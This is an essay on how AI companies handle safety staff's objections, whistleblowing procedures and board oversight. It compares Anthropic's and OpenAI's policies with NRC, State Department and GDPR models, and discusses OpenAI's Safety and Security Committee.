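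OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

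Ryan Beiermeister was a vice-president at OpenAI whose team wrote rules for the use of its products. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed her in January, citing sex discrimination against a male colleague. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

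In every case, the employer gave a reason other than the employee's dissent, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Those reasons may be true, but to test them, an investigator would have to know whether the employee broke the cited rule, how the company treated others who broke it, and who began looking for a violation and when. Outsiders seldom learn any of this. Google investigated Gebru's departure and promised in February 2021 to change how it handled some exits, but didn't publish its findings.

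### Why these cases do not give a rate

Suppose that over several years 200 safety employees at various companies press a serious objection and 300 don't. The companies dismiss four of the first group and six of the second. The dismissal rate is 2% in both groups, so objecting made no difference to it in this example, but journalists write about the four who objected. Retaliation could just as easily be more common than it appears from the news, because journalists don't report slow promotions and some of the 300 may have kept quiet out of fear.

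Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem if people choose them because something dramatic happened. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing had harmed careers in 13 to 17 of its 30 cases (43–57%). These cases show what can happen to people who report wrongdoing, but they don't mean that half of the testers who object to a launch will suffer for it, since most of those testers never go outside the company.

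Even an unproven case can affect other employees. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk. A company that believes it dismissed someone fairly therefore has a reason to let an independent person review the decision. It could also publish promotion and dismissal rates for safety staff who recorded objections and for those who didn't, though a team of 20 would be too small for the rates to mean much.

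### Ways to limit an employer's power

A fixed term protects a head of safety from sudden removal, but only if it is long enough. With a one-year term, like those on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, she would make almost every decision with reappointment only months away. A single term of, say, four years would remove the need to please whoever decides on reappointment. But she would still want a good job afterwards, perhaps at the same company, and the limit would also push out people who are good at the work.

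Another remedy is to require the board's consent before managers can dismiss the head of safety. European Union banking law requires the board, in its supervisory role, to approve the removal of a bank's head of risk in advance. For junior testers, a board would probably approve whatever managers proposed, but a committee that included safety staff from another division could hear their cases more carefully. The committee would need access to the evidence, because a company can almost always find some rule that an employee has broken.

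Separate promotion panels deal with the slower penalties, but they have weaknesses too. Google long used committees of engineers from outside the candidate's team. Michael Lynch, an engineer who left in 2018, wrote that a committee had turned him down for lack of measurable impact, and that he then chose projects to suit the committee. People who haven't seen the work rely more on numbers, and launches are easy to count. A panel for testers would need safety specialists, and it should read the original reports as well as the manager's summary.

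AI companies could also stop tying testers' pay to launches. European banking law similarly requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of how the business they oversee performs. An AI company could apply this to bonuses fairly easily. Shares are harder, because their value depends on the whole company. Testers paid in cash instead would lose nothing when a launch slipped, but researchers might become rich while they did not, and the best testers would ask to transfer. It seems more realistic to let testers keep some unvested shares if they are dismissed without proven misconduct.

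A company can also reward the people testers have to persuade. Some ethics staff in Ali's study suggested bonuses for product teams that make a product less biased or cancel a harmful one, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). A bonus for cancelling products might encourage teams to start doomed ones, but a modest reward for reporting a serious fault early would carry less of that risk.

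### The protected data protection officer

The European Union already gives similar protection to another kind of internal critic. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, advises on the law and monitors compliance, but has no veto. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. An organisation that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

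The protection covers penalties as well as dismissal, so in principle it includes a refused promotion. Its weakness is that it applies only to penalties "for performing his tasks", and an employer can give another reason. German law goes further when an organisation is required to appoint an officer, allowing dismissal only for a serious cause. Leistritz, an engineering company, dismissed its officer in 2018, saying it was reorganising and would hire an outside one. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Germany could keep its stricter rule, provided it didn't prevent the removal of an officer who was unqualified or failed to do the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court then held the dismissal invalid.

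The EU's own institutions follow even stricter rules. They appoint data protection officers for renewable terms of three to five years, and they can remove an officer early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the post and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator, consents. An AI company could also set fixed terms and require outside consent for early removal, but it would first have to find a body willing to judge such disputes.

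The best broad evidence on data protection officers comes from a survey by 25 data protection authorities, which the European Data Protection Board published in January 2024. The survey received more than 17,000 responses, and most of the officers who responded said they had the necessary skills and received no instructions on how to do their work. The authorities also found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. The encouraging answers may be less reliable because respondents were answering regulators who could fine their organisations. The survey also didn't compare protected officers with unprotected ones, so it can't show that the ban on dismissal made anyone more candid.

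Regulators have acted against conflicts of interest, which are easier to prove than motives. In 2022, Berlin's data protection authority fined a company €525,000 because its data protection officer was also managing director of two firms whose data processing he had to supervise. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the following year that a data protection officer can't also hold a post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A comparable rule for AI safety would probably disqualify Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also its chief science officer.

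## Raising disagreement inside the company

Protection from dismissal does a tester little good if nobody has to answer her objection. The kind of answer she needs depends on what she is objecting to. In the invented case, she could have any of three complaints. Her manager may have broken a rule by deleting the two disputed runs from the report, since the safety framework requires the company to record every run. Or the vice-president may have followed the rules but made the wrong judgement when he used his authority to decide what counts as a success. Or she may think the rule itself is inadequate, even though everybody followed it, because the 20% line is too high when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

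An investigator with access to the files can find out whether somebody deleted two runs. To judge whether it was reasonable to exclude them, the company needs another specialist to read the same logs. If the complaint is that the standard draws the line in the wrong place, it has to reach people who can amend the standard. A company that looks only for broken rules will find none in the last two cases and close the complaints, yet safety staff often disagree about such things. David Robinson, for example, objected to fixing flaws after release, which OpenAI does openly.

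### One report under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It first published the reporting policy in December 2025, then released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and to the public in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries, according to Anthropic (2026).

Suppose the tester works there and thinks leaving out the two runs broke the RSP. She can first ask informally whether what she saw would be a violation, without accusing anyone. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can file a formal report, anonymously if she prefers. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or another senior leader investigates, and the board receives an update every quarter. Anthropic forbids retaliation, which it defines to include denying someone a promotion or taking away their projects. Naming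 these penalties in advance helps her because they are the ones a manager can most easily explain away.

The policy's weakness is that executives still investigate complaints. The RSO could have to judge whether a launch he had approved complied with a rule he had interpreted. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, noted that complaints about the RSO himself went to Anthropic's president in the December version. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. Using executives has a practical advantage, since they can open any file and stop a launch the same afternoon. But they could still act quickly on a complaint if someone else decided whether it was justified.

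The quarterly update is also slow. If the tester reports twelve days before a launch and updates come every 91 days, there is only about a 13% chance that an update will fall before the launch. Otherwise, the directors would find out before the launch only if somebody chose to tell them.

AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only the RSP, and Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. In the Future of Life Institute's company survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said it accepts credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements. The tester could argue there for a lower line, but a post doesn't by itself oblige anyone to reply.

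### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI accepts all three kinds of complaint but handles them differently. Its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include weak safeguards, gaps in launch procedures and any other good-faith worry that a product could cause harm.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. An investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and determines whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. The company may also inform the board's Audit Committee.

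At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults specialists. They determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

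In the tester's case, Compliance would want to know whether the vice-president had heard her argument about the two runs. If he had, the review could end there, even if he was wrong. OpenAI reasons that safety questions need a lot of context and that people can disagree about them in good faith, so colleagues should normally settle them in the course of their work. That is fair up to a point, since a compliance officer can't reread hacking logs. A review that passes information upwards is also useful, as the stalled warning before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

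The dividing line between the routes is harder to defend. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it treats a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if it is intentional or illegal. So an employee who reports that a team carelessly skipped a required test may get a review with no deadline, while a colleague who reports bullying gets an investigation and an update within a month.

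OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticise people who have raised concerns, but a manager who wrote a bad review in revenge would also call it honest feedback. For some kinds of complaint, OpenAI may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. If the tester's case closed in June, any check would be over by mid-August, months before her annual review in December.

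### When the content reveals the author

Both companies let employees report anonymously. OpenAI says it can't see the metadata of reports on its Integrity Line and can exchange messages with the person who filed a report without learning who they are. According to OpenAI (2026), the service began in April 2024.

The details in an anonymous hotline report can reveal who wrote it. Suppose only four people saw the disputed test: the tester, her manager and the two engineers who went through the logs. An anonymous report about runs 14 and 31 must have come from one of them. With no other information, the vice-president would give each a 25% chance of being the author. But he remembers that the tester objected in a meeting and thinks she is nine times as likely to have written it as any of the others, which Raises her probability to 75%. Each follow-up question the author answers narrows the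 possibilities further.

A company could give more people access to the results. If 40 employees could read the test record, and the vice-president still thought the tester nine times as likely as any of the others to be the source, her share of the suspicion would fall to about 19%. OpenAI's employees can request summaries of test results, which helps protect a source in this way. But wider access to dangerous test details would increase the risk of leaks. An investigator can also ask for every excluded run from the last ten launches, so that the request doesn't point to one report.

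Anonymous reporting works best when someone has broken a rule and the files can prove it without the reporter's testimony. It is much less useful when a tester disputes a judgement, because she has to argue about details that only a few people know, which could identify her. For such disputes, she needs a procedure for disagreeing under her own name.

### The nuclear regulator's differing professional opinions

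The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has such a procedure for its own staff. Employees can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established technical, legal or policy position without alleging that anyone broke a rule. *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) contains the current rules.

The employee normally discusses the matter with managers first. If that fails, she files a statement describing the agency's position, her own, what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt hers, and what it should do instead. She may propose members for the review panel, in order of preference. The programme's manager aims to screen the filing within ten business days and may try to broker an agreement. If they don't reach an agreement, a panel of specialists who are independent of the issue reviews it and makes recommendations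 to a senior official, who must give the employee a decision with reasons. She can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Much of this would suit an AI company. Employees get working time to prepare their opinions, and managers must make sure that filing one doesn't count against them in performance appraisals. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file for her and relay messages, although the agency warns that it can't always protect her identity. It doesn't accept fully anonymous opinions in this programme.

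Employees also cite documents by their number in the agency's records system instead of attaching copies. This rule would matter at OpenAI, where mishandling restricted data is misconduct and Compliance both receives safety concerns and investigates misconduct. A tester who copied the logs to support her objection could be investigated by the same team she sent it to.

The NRC procedure is slow, with a goal of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or more than 42 weeks altogether. Officials can act sooner on an immediate danger, but an AI company would usually have released the model long before an ordinary case ended. The procedure also covers only positions that the agency has already adopted. While a document is still in draft, staff use a separate "non-concurrence" process, which is closer to what a tester needs before a launch.

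Charts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission show that staff filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees. That may mean that informal discussion settles most disagreements or that people are afraid to file, and the count alone doesn't show which. In 2018 the agency commissioned a study of reprisals and their chilling effect, which it cited as one reason for revising the rules in 2023. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) covers four sessions with former commissioners, managers and staff, one of which was partly about improving the non-concurrence process.

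In 2013, Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the reactors no longer met the terms of their licence. A panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. It then published the file, so other engineers could compare his argument with the reply.

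### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a similar channel since 1971. The State Department's Dissent Channel is for disagreement over foreign policy, and users don't have to show that a colleague did anything wrong. The department's manual excludes personnel and management complaints. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, who work directly for the Secretary of State and share them with other senior officials. Under the manual, the staff should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60.

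Senior officials read messages sent through the State Department's dissent channel, but using it can put a dissenter's career at risk. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a message in which 20 American officials condemned their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled Blood. In January 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave, although the department's rules prohibit reprisals.

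Twenty-three officials at the US embassy in Kabul warned in July 2021 that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and urged the State Department to speed up evacuations. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, read the message and replied. The US government was already planning evacuation flights, so it is hard to say how much the warning changed. Two years later, Blinken at first refused to give the message to a congressional committee, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. He eventually let members read it with the names removed. An AI company could also let outside reviewers read employees' dissents with the names removed.

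The table compares what each procedure accepts.

| Procedure | Broken rule | Wrong judgement | Inadequate rule | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP reporting policy | Investigated, if it concerns the RSP | Outside the policy unless it amounts to a breach | Outside the policy; forum for suggestions | RSO or another senior leader |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Investigated if illegal or intentional, otherwise reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Compliance, with specialists |
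| NRC differing professional opinion | Misconduct goes to other offices | Accepted | Accepted | Independent panel, then a senior official |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Outside the channel | Accepted | Accepted | Policy Planning Staff |

### How outsiders rate the companies' policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the broadest comparison of companies' reporting policies. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good reporting policy, most of them taken from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and gave zero where they found no information. A separate panel of seven experts then graded each company's governance as a whole. These are the institute's scores for five of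 the companies, with an overall score that is the average of the five parts.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
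| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The other four companies scored 0.5 or less. Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey. The institute scored xAI on its answers from the year before, when xAI claimed to cover only concerns about violations of law.

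Google's score came within a tenth of a point of Anthropic's, although Google hadn't published a full policy. Its code of conduct is public, but much of its score is based on survey answers that outsiders can't check. Meta was still developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. Reports would ultimately go to its chief AI officer, its director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance function. The chief AI officer is also responsible for Meta's AI products.

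Some of the scores are doubtful. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy provides for it. Full marks for that item would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6. But OpenAI also received full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, and it promises to meet those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. For a safety concern, both deadlines would score zero, and OpenAI's average would be 4.8 even with full marks for anonymous communication. The index doesn't score disagreement over a judgement separately from a reported violation, so a tester who disagrees with a judgement can't tell from a company's total how it would treat her.

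All nine companies scored zero on tracking how well their whistleblowing systems work and on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after a case. AIWI reported that Anthropic had once shared some figures on the use of its system, in a review with METR, but had not committed to doing so regularly. According to the Future of Life Institute, large companies in other industries, such as Siemens and Volkswagen, publish annual statistics.

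Without such figures, employees have to guess how risky it is to report internally. In US Securities and Exchange Commission data cited by AIWI, about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two percentages describe different groups. If they described the same one, internal reporters would be more than six times as likely as the rest to suffer retaliation, but the real difference could be much larger or smaller, partly because an employer can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about. AIWI also warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, so employees may have to rely on the employer's willingness to keep a promise of protection.

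### A procedure that fits a launch date

A usable procedure needs a written reply, a deadline, a reviewer outside the reporting line and a record that the board sees. The invented company could provide all four in the twelve days before its launch.

On the first day, the tester adds a page to the release file, citing the logs by number. A specialist from another division or an outside firm, who doesn't answer to the vice-president, has four working days to read the logs. He replies in writing on whether it was reasonable to exclude the two runs, with reasons she can check. If she still disagrees, her page and his reply go to the directors before the launch. Her complaint about the 20% threshold has a longer deadline for a reply, perhaps 60 days, because changing the threshold in a week would be unwise. The company can extend either deadline only with the consent of someone who has no stake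 in the launch, much as an NRC office must ask the agency's Office of Enforcement for more time.

The chief executive must answer an objection but can still release the model. This should also discourage people from objecting just to block a launch. If the company has 20 launches a year, each launch draws three objections, and each objection takes four days to review, the reviews take 240 working days a year, or slightly more than one full-time job. It may be harder to find a reviewer who understands the tests and has no ties to the people who ran them.

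A tester who files a formal written objection against her vice-president may find it harder to work with him afterwards, and colleagues who could have settled the matter by talking may start writing for the record. The NRC's preference for informal discussion first is sensible, provided the tester can decide when the discussion has failed.

The board's page on the launch would then show both figures, 17.5% without the two runs and 22.5% with them, followed by the tester's reason for counting the runs and the reviewer's reply.

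## Board oversight by directors who are not safety specialists

The invented company's directors have now seen both figures, and they formally have more power than anyone else there. A board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, demand any document, question any employee and delay a launch until it is satisfied. But if none of these directors has ever run a test like the tester's, they would probably choose between 17.5% and 22.5% by asking the chief executive, who wants the launch, or the head of safety, who works for him.

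Directors of most large companies depend on managers for information. They have other main jobs, meet a few times a year and read what the managers send them. In finance they have some protection, because accountants follow public standards and an outside auditor checks the accounts. AI safety reports have no comparable standard. A manager who wants quick approval can, without lying, choose which tests to summarise or send the directors 200 pages the evening before the meeting.

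A director with no technical training can still ask good questions. She can ask who disagreed with a result and whether the board can hear from that person. She can also ask whether anybody proposed leaving out two runs before seeing how the model had scored, and what a six-week delay would cost the company. She will understand the answers, but she can't judge whether a network with a mistake in it was a fair test, so she has to trust somebody on that point.

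### What generalists bring

Boards still have good reasons to want directors who are not safety specialists. AI safety is a small field, and many of its members have worked for the same few companies, so they may accept a practice because everyone they know accepts it. A director from an airline might be the first to ask why a company would release a model with a flaw it has already found. Release decisions also raise legal and financial questions, and in a crisis a board needs members who have dealt with regulators and lawsuits.

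In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible share offering in 2027. Vince was once chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, so he has experience of giving unwelcome news to the people who bring in revenue. However, Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. The two may therefore be free of AI researchers' assumptions but still lack independence from OpenAI.

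### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, including the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024). They had plenty of expertise but were reviewing their own work. Four months later the company replaced the SSC with an independent committee of four directors, none of them an OpenAI employee, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). This made the committee more independent but removed most of its technical knowledge. "Company leadership" would brief the directors on safety evaluations, and they would have regular contact with safety staff.

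The table lists those four directors and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

| Member | Background | Also on the company's board? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | No |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes |
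| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Yes |

The committee's present powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose this. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In return for not opposing the change, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains California's, and a parallel statement contains Delaware's.

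Under these agreements, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees safety practices in development and deployment, and it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, these issues include everything the SSC's members do and decide. A director who supported a costly delay would therefore have a legal defense if investors objected.

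The agreements also let the attorneys general oversee the directors. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the Foundation's directors must check in with the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and the company's senior staff must do so every quarter. The attorneys general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

The SSC's practical powers are less clear. The Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreements, still leaves release decisions to the chief executive and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt one. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the SSC a right of approval, or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The definition matters because some of the riskiest decisions, such as restarting the hacking evaluation a few days before the Hugging Face break-in, aren't releases.

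Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public knows less about the Safety Advisory Group's record. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why. If the executives agreed both times, the committee hasn't yet had to delay a model over their objections.

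### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, doubts the SSC is equipped for its job. The members are all part-time, and in September 2026 the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The company must provide the Foundation with personnel and resources at no cost. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), this includes access to its models and employees. That would help, but analysts on loan from OpenAI would still depend on it for their careers.

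Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain finds this testimony alarming. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have been thinking of oversight, but his answer left out the nonprofit's most important power.

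Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If they approve an ambitious release schedule as directors of the company, they are unlikely to condemn it as directors of the Foundation. One benefit of the overlap is that these directors hear about commercial plans early. But if the SSC has the five members in the table, three of them sit on both boards and can outvote Kolter and Christiano.

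Some directors also have personal financial interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, lists D'Angelo as a shareholder in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion contract to supply OpenAI. The shares give D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee, a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, although delaying one model wouldn't cancel the contract.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It chose Christiano on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The same campaign site calls this the "bare minimum". OpenAI did appoint no more directors than required, but it could have chosen someone less worried about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the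 next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

The agreements also require an annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to state in the report when the SSC had used its powers, how the committee had learned of safety incidents and what resources it had. No report had appeared by September, and it isn't clear whether one has appeared since.

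If it goes ahead, California's lawsuit against OpenAI could establish whether anybody told the SSC about the warnings in May and June. The state sued on November 16 over the testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General had relied on the nonprofit Foundation to oversee safety, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names it as a defendant alongside the company. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

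### A major model every eight weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 392 days later, on September 3, 2026. It released GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6 in between. That makes seven launches after GPT-5, or one every 56 days on average, not counting smaller variants. The gaps were uneven, and GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after only 29 days.

If a committee member spent a day and a half reading the reports on a new model, a day questioning the people who wrote them, and another day following up and deciding, each launch would take her 28 hours. At six and a half launches a year, she would spend 182 hours on launches alone. Directors of American public companies typically report spending around 250 hours a year on the whole job. SSC members also have to follow security, incidents and changes to the safety framework, those on both boards have the company's ordinary business as well,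 and D'Angelo runs another company.

Members can save time by reading summaries, but then whoever writes the summaries has much of the committee's power. Quarterly meetings wouldn't be enough either, since a company could release and replace two models between meetings.

### Anthropic's board and trust

In February 2026, Anthropic's six directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, investor Yasmin Razavi, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps, who runs a data company. Only Dario Amodei had a background in AI research, so the board's main technical expert was the chief executive it was supposed to oversee.

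The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is meant to counterbalance Anthropic's investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their main power is to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. Until May 2025 they had chosen only Kreps.

The first five trustees came mostly from global health, policy and charity. Christiano, the only AI safety researcher among them, left in 2024. Later appointees included Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. People with these backgrounds might handle a crisis well, but they would need help to understand a disputed hacking test.

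Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval when choosing reviewers, according to the company. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. Reviewers have to know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic promises that reviewers may publish concerns about how it behaved during the review. These powers suit trustees without technical training, who can now put their questions to someone the executives don't employ. However, the trustees can't use them to stop a launch, and they have to know when a review is worth requesting.

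There are other reasons to doubt the trust's independence besides the one Mowshowitz raised over the 2026 share filing. When Anthropic created the LTBT, it included a "failsafe" that allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the arrangement. Directors chosen by the trust also owe duties to stockholders, as Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024. They have some room to put safety first because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its certificate, quoted in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But directors of such companies ordinarily balance the public benefit against profit, whereas OpenAI's agreements require its directors to leave profit out of safety decisions.

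### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A board with undisputed legal power can also fail to enforce its decisions. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote in the dismissal.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and already had rights to much of its technology, so it could have continued the work with the same people. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. By November 21 the directors could keep Altman out only if they were prepared to lose almost all the staff, and they agreed to take him back. Three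 of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had changed his mind and signed the letter.

Lack of expertise doesn't explain why the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 failed to keep him out. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. The directors had explained so little that staff and investors had no particular reason to side with them. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. On both accounts, the directors had stopped trusting Altman, whom they relied on for information.

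Delaying a launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and few employees would resign over a six-week delay. The board can therefore use this power more easily, which fits Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back. But if a chief executive refused to accept a delay, the board would have to threaten to remove him, and everyone would remember the events of 2023. A public share offering would add a different pressure, because news of a delay could lower the value of employees' shares the same day.

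### The legal duty to monitor safety

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors to monitor their company. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to do so, but these lawsuits usually fail early. Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks or by knowingly ignoring warnings from the system they had.

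In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued the company's directors, alleging that managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food. Two years later, a lower Delaware court allowed a similar lawsuit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. That case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Both courts decided only that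 the shareholders had alleged enough to continue, not that the directors were liable.

Directors of an AI company would be most exposed to an oversight claim if they never discussed model safety. Directors with a safety committee, scheduled meetings and good minutes would be fairly secure, because the law requires a good-faith effort but doesn't require them to understand what they hear. Any damages would go to the company, so people harmed by its models would have to sue on other grounds.

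### How banks inform their directors

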